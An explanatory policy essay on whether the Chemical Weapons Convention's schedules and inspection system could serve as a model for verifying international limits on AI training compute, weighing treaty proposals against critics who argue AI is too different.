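# The Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for AI treaties and verification

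## How the Chemical Weapons Convention checks a mostly civilian industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and allows inspectors to visit the civilian factories that could make them. It opened for signature in 1993, came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Writers on AI governance are interested in it because AI, like chemistry, is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Can countries use a treaty to police a technology found throughout civilian industry, and does this one show how to do it for AI?

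The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it. The Convention bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and it required those that had stocks to destroy them. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and all of it has been destroyed. Fourteen states also declared 97 weapons factories, which they have since destroyed or converted.

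Nerve agent has no civilian use, so inspectors could count the stockpiles and watch them being destroyed. It is harder to make sure that nobody starts making chemical weapons again inside an ordinary chemical plant, and that task is permanent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is responsible for it. Diplomats call this work verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping a treaty.

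### What counts as a weapon

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* counts every toxic chemical as a weapon, along with every precursor (a chemical that reacts to form a toxic one), unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The treaty uses this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, instead of a closed list of banned substances. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity.

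The clause about types and quantities makes the rule workable because inspectors cannot observe intent directly, but they can measure a stock of chemicals and ask what it is for. A plastics maker can justify holding several hundred tonnes of a poisonous gas if its orders require that much, but a state with no industry to use the gas could not justify the same amount.

The rule also covers substances that the drafters never thought of. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists. The head of the OPCW said in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that this made no difference, because any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity is use of a chemical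 weapon, whether the substance comes from an animal or a laboratory.

An inspector cannot use the criterion to decide which of the world's thousands of chemical plants to visit, so the treaty needs lists.

### Three schedules and a catch-all

The convention ranks chemicals in lists, called schedules, by weighing their danger against their civilian use. These schedules determine what states must report and where inspectors routinely go.

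Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A state may possess at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protective work. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 lists dangerous chemicals that industry may produce in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that plastics makers now need in very large amounts.

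The treaty also has a catch-all category for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Their products may be harmless, but some of their reactors and pipework could be used to make chemical weapons. The treaty sets a lower reporting threshold for products that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. It exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

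| Class | Example | A site must be declared above (per year) | Routine inspection applies above (per year) | Minimum notice | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g, or any amount for protective work | Every declared facility | 24 hours | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 10 |
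| Unlisted organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 130 |

The Schedule 2 figures given here are for precursors. The thresholds for toxic chemicals on the same list are lower. The lowest are for BZ, an incapacitating agent, at 1 kg for declaration and 10 kg for inspection.

States can change the schedules without renegotiating the whole treaty. Any member may propose a change, which is approved if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the full membership decides. Schedule 1 gained four entries in 2020.

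### One chemical from factory to inspection

Suppose a British ink maker uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. British law requires the company to report what it does with the chemical to a national authority, an office that every member state must set up. The company has no direct duty to the OPCW. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year in this way, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

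The authority then sends the OPCW a declaration giving the site's owner and address and the plant's main activities and capacity. It also states how much thiodiglycol, in tonnes, the site produced, processed, consumed, imported or exported over the year, and for what purpose. Separately, the state reports national totals, with imports and exports broken down by country, so that one state's exports can be compared with another's imports. Declarations on the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and plans for the next year are due at least 60 days before it begins. Britain filed its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and its Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026 in September 2025, according to the UK government.

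Of the 88 states that declared relevant plants or activities for 2023, 68 did so on time (OPCW, 2025). A more basic weakness is in the national laws that require companies to report. According to an OPCW (2026) note on counter-terrorism, 131 of the 193 members had reported a full set of implementing laws, and another 36 had reported part of one. The remaining 26 had either reported no such law or sent no information.

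Fifteen tonnes is above the ten-tonne threshold, so the ink maker can expect routine inspections, which check its declaration and imply no accusation. The first should come within a year of the first declaration. Inspectors use it to assess how much risk the site poses, which determines how often they return, up to two routine inspections a year. They give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours.

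Plant staff begin with a briefing of no more than three hours. The inspectors then check that the site is making no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical (the main concern here is mustard gas), that the declared tonnages are right, and that no thiodiglycol has been diverted. They may follow the chemical from the delivery bay along the feed lines to the reaction vessels and out to storage and waste treatment. They also trace it through the firm's records. If the firm bought 15 tonnes, used 12 in ink and has one in its tanks, it has to explain the other two.

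The treaty provides for sampling at Schedule 2 sites to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. At Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants, sampling is optional, and samples leave the site only if a question remains unresolved and the inspected state agrees. Plant or government staff normally take the samples while inspectors watch, and the state may keep duplicates. Samples are analyzed on site where possible, and any sample sent off-site goes to at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW.

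The inspectors' report is due within ten days and stays confidential. If something remains unexplained, the inspectors notify OPCW headquarters at once, and the staff there must tell the Executive Council about any doubt they cannot settle with the state concerned.

### The odds of a visit

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025. For the number of sites open to inspection the best available figure is an old one: the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), citing the OPCW in about 2008, put it at 5,177. If each inspection goes to a different site, the average site's chance of a visit in a given year is

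200 ÷ 5,177 ≈ 3.9%,

or about one in 26. At that rate a site would have roughly a two-in-three chance of getting through a whole decade without seeing an inspector. The age of the figure matters less than one might fear. With 4,000 sites the yearly chance would be 5%, and with 6,000 it would be 3.3%.

The OPCW was doing 241 inspections a year when the treaty had 191 members, but it planned only 210 for 2026. Its Director-General warned in March that rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from doing even that many. Inspections are due to return to 241 in 2027 under the agreed budget, which the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed.

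Few sites face the average odds, though. Schedule 1 facilities are under systematic verification, and Schedule 2 sites get an initial inspection and then further ones according to risk. For Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants, a computer selects sites at random, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each plant. Each state's combined annual limit for these two groups is three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites in them, up to a maximum of 20 inspections.

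The cap favours states with large industries. A state with 20 such sites can receive at most four inspections, enough to cover one site in five, while a state with 1,000 sites can receive at most 20, enough to cover one in fifty. India seems to have reached the limit. Its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists exactly 20 inspections of these kinds in both 2014 and 2017, and no more than that in any year from 2011 to mid-2024.

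Odds like these might worry a company tempted to cut corners, but hardly a government that wanted a secret arsenal. Routine inspectors visit only declared sites, and the government would build its plant somewhere else. The treaty has a separate procedure for undeclared sites.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection can go to any place on a member's territory or under its control, declared or not. Only another member state, not the OPCW's own staff, can request one. None has ever taken place, so what follows describes the procedure as written. Article IX of the treaty establishes the right to request an inspection, and Part X of its Verification Annex sets the timetable. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces Part X as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

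The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must name the accused state and the type of site, identify the treaty provisions the accusing state thinks may have been breached, and supply the information behind its concern. To keep the warning short, the accusing state can provide the exact location later, and the Director-General does not have to pass it to the accused state until 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

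The Council has 12 hours from the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council does not reach 31 votes in time, the inspection goes ahead.

The accused state can still delay access after the inspectors land. It has 24 hours to propose a wider boundary than the one the accuser drew around the site, and it must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival. Talks about the boundary can then continue for another 72 hours, after which the state's version prevails. Whichever boundary is used, the state must provide access within the area originally requested no later than 108 hours after the team landed. Including the 12 hours' notice, five days can pass between the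 warning and the inspectors' entry. The wait is much shorter at sites the state has already declared.

A state could move a good deal of equipment in five days. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, it must therefore start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over this monitoring when they reach the perimeter, where they may also examine outgoing vehicles and sample air, soil and waste water. People on foot and private cars may leave unsearched.

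Inspectors inside a site work under managed access, which lets the site protect its secrets while still showing them what they need to judge compliance. The state may clear papers from desks, shroud equipment and log off computers. It may let inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, which would miss an unlisted poison such as epibatidine. In exchange, wherever the state refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding has nothing to do with the accusation. For instance, it may lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

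The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. The final report sets out the facts and describes how much access and cooperation the team received, so any obstruction is on record. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If there was abuse, the Council can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

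### Who decides, and what they can do to a violator

The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff under the Director-General. They collect facts for governments to interpret. The Secretariat also depends on governments to initiate its work. In March 2026, after being asked in effect to do more about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such situations.

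The Executive Council handles suspected violations first. Its 41 members serve two-year terms and come from every region, and 16 of the seats usually go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Most substantive decisions need the support of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote, is above the Council. It tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

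If the Council finds a problem, it consults the state and can ask it to fix the problem by a set date. If the state ignores the request, the Conference may restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges under the treaty. For serious breaches, the Conference may also recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, but each government decides whether to adopt them. The OPCW cannot fine anyone or force its way into a site, and Article VIII bars it from expelling a member. A state may leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

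The most serious cases go to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, including Russia, which several governments accuse of using chemical weapons.

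## The case for copying its inspection system for AI

The OPCW can do little to punish a state that cheats, other than suspend its rights under the treaty, but it can send inspectors. Some advocates of an AI treaty think these inspections are the part worth copying. One way to judge how much inspectors add is to look at a similar treaty that has none.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans a whole class of weapons, as the chemical treaty does. Its members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Nobody has a right to check those reports, and the treaty's support office has a staff of three.

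In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the chemical and biological weapons treaties to find lessons for AI. Their main evidence is that the Soviet Union signed the biological treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. Biopreparat employed over 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for launch on intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned how large it was only after two of its scientists defected, one in 1989 and one in 1992. Wasil and colleagues blame the treaty's reliance on self-reporting and conclude that an AI agreement would need strong inspection powers.

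The comparison cannot show how much difference inspectors make, because biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry. A nerve-gas arsenal needs tonnes of ingredients, which an inspector can trace through purchase records and storage tanks. A biological weapons programme can grow bacteria from a tiny sample in equipment also used to make vaccines, so even inspectors might have missed Biopreparat. That programme also ended six years before the OPCW began work, so the OPCW never had a chance to catch anything like it.

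Governments once tried to model biological weapons inspections on the chemical ones. The US *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, from the mid-1990s, mentions American efforts to do this. Negotiators had a draft by 2001, but the United States rejected it. The US ambassador objected that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and according to Wasil and colleagues, the government also worried about exposing companies' secrets. An AI treaty would face the same two objections.

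### From chemical plants to data centres

Chemical inspectors can count tonnes of chemicals, and under the most detailed proposals, AI inspectors would count compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and for the most advanced models it takes thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, so governments could count them more easily than software or ideas.

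*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares compute to the precursors of a chemical weapon. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop training runs above an agreed size, and uses the Convention as one of the models for this proposal.

In the proposed AI version of the convention's declarations, chipmakers would report how many powerful chips they make and who buys them. Each chip would have an identifier, so a registry could record every change of owner. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would verify the identity of large customers and log what they use. Inspectors could then compare a chipmaker's sales with a data centre's holdings, much as the OPCW compares one state's exports with another's imports.

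The AI equivalent of a routine inspection would be a data-centre audit. Suppose a site's chips could have performed 10^24 operations in a month, but its operator declared jobs that used only 60% of that. The operator would have to show that the chips were otherwise idle, just as an ink maker has to explain two missing tonnes of thiodiglycol.

The auditors would need records that the operator could not fake. One idea is to seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor, which issues a receipt for every stage of a computation. The auditors could then add up the receipts to find the total compute used to produce a finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues say this hardware needs several more years of research. A cruder control might take less than a year to develop. It would use software to stop existing chips after a set number of operations until the owner obtains a new licence.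 A skilled and well-funded cheat might be able to get around it.

Challenge inspections would cover sites that a government suspects of exceeding the limits. In *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*, Walker (2024) recalls from a career in the British foreign ministry that negotiators added challenge inspections to the Convention because routine inspections could never cover every site a cheat might use.

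Large data centres may be easier to find than secret chemical plants, because they use a lot of space and electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says intelligence agencies could probably locate one with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. To find smaller ones, governments would have to go through sales records, interview technicians and use the police.

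The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the clearest counterpart to the Convention's schedules. The institute argues that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, developers could carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors could monitor them. Larger runs would be illegal. These limits are strict enough to ban a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A government that wanted a milder treaty could keep the same structure and raise the limits.

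Under the Convention's general purpose criterion, whether a chemical is prohibited depends on what it is for. The draft mostly ignores purpose. It treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, though its technical body could exempt work on things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

Like the schedules, the limits would have to change with the technology. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22, close to the bottom of the monitored range. To slow this decline, the draft would restrict research into more efficient methods. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change the limits immediately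 for 30 days, after which the governing council would have to agree. That would be much quicker than changing the Convention's schedules.

The draft departs from the Convention on challenge inspections. The OPCW's Executive Council can only vote to stop an inspection, whereas the draft's council has to approve each one. The draft council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website If Anyone Builds It, borrows the OPCW's three governing bodies and even their names, but a majority of its 15-member council still has to approve an inspection. The Convention's rule is stronger because an accused state needs a great many allies to keep inspectors out.

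### How quickly a cluster reaches the limits

How much time would inspectors have? Scher and colleagues put the speed of an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. Chips rarely work at full speed during training, so assume 50% utilisation, as the draft does in its cost estimates. One chip then performs

990 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.28 × 10^19 FLOP per day.

One chip would take about 234 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about 23,400 days to reach 10^24. More chips shorten the time in proportion.

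| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban starts) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.6 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit, which is right only if the chips run at nearly full speed. Every figure in the table would be lower with newer, faster chips.

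The draft requires each government to find and register every cluster on its territory that is more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of exactly 16 could stay off the register. That is fairly safe as far as the ban is concerned, because the owner would need four years to break it, as the table shows. But the same cluster could exceed the lower limit in about two weeks with no inspector nearby, so monitoring at that level would depend on small owners reporting themselves.

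A cheater could also link small clusters together. If the links did not slow them down, 63 clusters of 16 chips would finish an illegal run in 23 days. The draft forbids this, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a run split into many small pieces may be hard to detect.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 5.6 hours, while governments might update their registers only every 90 days. An OPCW-style visit every few years would be of little use. The draft therefore has American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and inspectors from both countries must approve in writing before any monitored run begins.

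### Who would do the inspecting

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses past treaties to examine whether countries should inspect each other or have an international body do it. The article came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so it is a quick look at the data and not a full study. It uses a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts inspectors into three groups: those sent by the treaty's members, those from a new organisation that the treaty created, and those borrowed from an existing organisation.

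In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as support for an international inspectorate for AI. They argue that a large group of countries could not easily organise inspections of one another, and that a violator would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

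The tenfold difference rests on very few cases, since the whole database has only 99 mechanisms and 4.9% of the two-country ones is at most four. Even among the larger treaties, institutions did the inspecting less than half the time. The figures also show what governments chose, which may not be what worked best. An AI treaty could have many members and still depend mainly on two of them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does.

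A second finding fits the compute calculation better. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty, for example, has a worldwide monitoring system of 337 facilities.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would combine the two approaches. Their AI organisation would resemble the OPCW as an institution, especially in how it worked with industry, but it would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits second. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud activity, along with measurements that companies volunteered from their own systems. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when something looked odd or a member state asked. Some warning signs would automatically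 trigger a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues have doubts about how far the comparison with arms control holds for AI.

This arrangement suits training runs that last hours or weeks. Its main weakness is its reliance on voluntary data. Electricity use can show that a data centre is busy, but a centre training a new model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Records from inside the building would help most to tell them apart, but anyone cheating would have no reason to volunteer them.

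Satellites and other national intelligence would also help. The database has ten clauses in which states promised not to interfere with such surveillance, all in treaties between two countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty with more parties should include such a clause, although none of the larger treaties they studied has one.

### Why chemical companies helped

Until the Convention, arms control had rarely affected private companies directly, as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Many chemical companies helped to write the treaty, even though it sent foreign inspectors into their plants.

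Chemical companies became involved gradually. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes visits to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States in the late 1970s. Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, organised them so that diplomats and experts could discuss problems that were not yet ready for formal talks. The industry began to take an active part in negotiations in 1986, according to India's National Authority in *Genesis and Historical Development*. By early 1989 negotiators could draw on a trial inspection at a working plant, and later that year the industry publicly backed a global ban at a conference in Canberra. In 1991 researchers published a study of how to verify the uses of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make ink. After the treaty came into force, companies also let the OPCW train inspectors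 in their plants.

One reason was reputation. American chemical companies had made Agent Orange, the toxic herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, and in 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 the industry's attitude to weapons work had changed so much that Occidental Chemical refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas.

The companies also got rules they could accept. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), whose members represent about 80% of world chemical production, set out its view for the treaty's 2008 review in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The ICCA had contributed to the treaty's rules on confidential information, and it wanted every country to apply the treaty so that no company gained an advantage by avoiding inspections. Companies also have a commercial reason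 to want their own government to join, because members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

The industry's support had limits. The ICCA described routine inspections as "a confidence-building measure rather than for detecting violations", and it opposed making them more intensive to catch cheats, which it saw as the job of challenge inspections. If AI companies help to design a treaty, they may well ask for similar limits on routine inspections.

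At least one AI company has said it wants its rivals to face the same rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that such one-sided promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A treaty would remove that excuse, but Sofi also points out that the leading companies have a strong incentive to avoid any rules that would restrict them more than their competitors.

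AI companies would also need to protect their secrets. A chemical inspector can check for mustard gas without learning how a company makes its ink. Scher and colleagues propose giving AI inspectors all the code and data for each monitored run, and copies of the model on request. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building, but they would still see much information valuable to a rival. Companies would probably prefer the sealed processors, which could report the size of a training run and little else.

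Trials would show whether this kind of inspection works for AI. A company could have its staff hide an undeclared training run in one of its data centres, then let outsiders audit the site to see if they find it.

Even then, AI companies would have more to lose than chemical companies did. Nerve gas was a tiny part of the chemical business, whereas a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would stop AI developers from training their next models. They would have much less reason to oppose a treaty that monitored large runs and allowed most of them.

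### A new organisation or the OPCW

Copying the OPCW is different from putting it in charge of AI. The Convention covers a poison that someone designs with AI and then makes, but not the AI model used to design it. Sofi notes that the OPCW cannot require a developer to hand over its safety tests or to consult inspectors before releasing a model.

The OPCW also has not asked for such powers in its main report on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, 15 experts make 16 recommendations, many about how the organisation could use AI itself, for example to process declarations and train inspectors. The experts suggest keeping a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical syntheses and warning those companies about misuse. They also advise the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers. It would need many more of them to inspect data centres, and Andersson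 Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation instead.

The AI commitments of autumn 2026 do not create an international inspection system. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies choose and pay these auditors, whereas OPCW inspectors work for an international body. In November, ten companies and six countries, not including the United States or China, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits, The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

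## The case that AI is too different from chemicals

Critics of the comparison argue that governments had reasons to give up chemical weapons that do not apply to AI. This matters for verification because inspectors can only check compliance with a treaty that governments have agreed to. Critics also argue that compliance would be much harder to judge at a data centre than at a chemical plant.

### What governments would have to give up

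*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reviews arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The major powers that gave up biological weapons, for instance, could rely on nuclear ones, and British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

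Chemical weapons fit this pattern. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre point out that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet the countries that have them keep them because nothing else is as effective. Gas does have some military value. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the think tank CNAS, the threat of gas alone makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. But the enemy can respond with gas of its own, and then both armies have to wear masks.

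Lamberth and Scharre judge whether a weapon is a good candidate for arms control by the desirability and feasibility of controlling it. Desirability weighs the weapon's military value against its horribleness, including the suffering it causes and the risk that it will destabilise relations between states. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep it, whether others can check, and how many countries have to join. A ban on AI would be much less clear than a ban on gas, because nobody agrees on exactly what counts as AI. However, few countries can train the most advanced models, which makes control more feasible.

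AI's usefulness, both military and civilian, makes limits on it less desirable to countries. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that countries can count and cap. It sees the US–Chinese rivalry as a contest between industries over chips, factories and talent. The compute proposals partly avoid this criticism because they count chips rather than weapons, but countries would still have to limit an industry that they think their future depends on.

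The argument about substitutes is hard to disprove, because almost every weapon has some substitute, and anyone who knows that a country gave up a weapon can usually point to a substitute afterwards. A better reply is that governments may come to fear losing control of AI. A system that its own makers cannot control is a poor weapon, and a country would lose little by giving it up. Lamberth and Scharre note that rulers have sometimes banned weapons that threatened their own power, as medieval popes did with the crossbow. But Sean Watts, a legal scholar whose work CNAS reviews, found that attempts to restrain such disruptive weapons rarely succeed.

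An AI treaty would also require both sides to share a fear of what AI could do. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Soviet and American leaders a common fear of nuclear war, which led them to negotiate a generation of treaties. He sees nothing similar for AI. In his view, China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear. He also warns that China might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down.

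Fear of retaliation may not deter countries from breaking an AI treaty. A country that uses gas can expect gas in return, but Emery-Xu and colleagues think a single breach of an AI treaty might give the violator such a large advantage that nobody could retaliate. If governments believe that, each has a reason to cheat first, and they will want much stronger verification than they accepted for chemicals.

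### Telling a forbidden model from a permitted one

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, but they see a difficulty in what it would have to look for. Chemical inspectors can check for the presence of a substance such as sarin, which has no civilian use. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same cluster of chips can train both a medical model and a cyberweapon.

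Comparing chips with sarin is a little unfair, because sarin is a finished weapon and chips are equipment. A data centre is more like a plant that makes the poison gas phosgene for plastics companies. Inspectors at that plant already have to ask how much phosgene there is and what it is for.

AI still differs from chemicals in some ways. Phosgene is used up when it goes into plastic, and the company's records can show where it went, but after a model has helped chemists design medicines, someone else can use it to design a poison. Software is also easier to change than a factory. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a country could show inspectors a permitted version of a program and install a forbidden one after they left.

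In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe offer a more general way to compare technologies, using two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need to get closer. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors will see many secrets unrelated to the treaty. A technology with low distinguishability and high integration falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but cannot accept them.

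They rated 24 technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. The table shows five of these cases, plus their forecast for AI.

| Technology | Military use easy to tell apart? | Military integration | Civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | Yes | Low | Low | Treaties with various kinds of verification |
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | No | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
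| Chemical, 1850–2020 | No | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, 1953–2020 | No | Low | High | Treaty without inspections |
| Cyber weapons, 1969–2020 | No | High | High | No treaty |
| AI (forecast) | No | High | High | Controls very unlikely |

The main difference between chemicals and AI is how much inspectors could learn about a country's other activities. Only a few specialised military units ever handled chemical weapons, so an inspector in a chemical plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. A data centre may serve a hospital, an intelligence agency and an air force on the same day, so an inspector there could learn about all three.

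Anti-satellite weapons are an example of a technology in the dead zone. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on them between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much about other American systems.

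But the table also shows a weakness in the theory. Chemical and biological technology have identical ratings, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biology in the dead zone, and only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Some other factor must explain the difference, possibly quantity, since a biological arsenal needs far less material than a chemical one. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, so AI is more like chemistry in this respect.

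A technology can also leave the dead zone or avoid it. In the 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed. After the Soviets put their missiles in underground silos, American analysts could tell the two apart, and treaties followed. In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose a similar change for AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would give military AI recognisable features, such as watermarks or separate hardware. This could help countries that want to prove their good behaviour, but a cheat would train its military model on civilian hardware. The scheme would also do nothing about a civilian model that became dangerous by accident.

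### What inspectors would learn

Secrecy is a problem for every inspection system, but Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, thinks the problem could get worse as monitoring improves. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China tell each other before starting any training run above a certain size. Inspectors would need records of chip use to check this. Even summary records, collected over months, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. AI tools would help inspectors find cheating, but also work out other secrets from the same data.

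Daley describes a feedback loop in which a country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other country is then less sure that the first is complying. Politicians who dislike the treaty call the remaining doubt unacceptable and demand more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying. Better analysis can speed up the loop, because each side has to consider what the other might learn from old data with future tools.

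Something like this happened in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary. The Soviets offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

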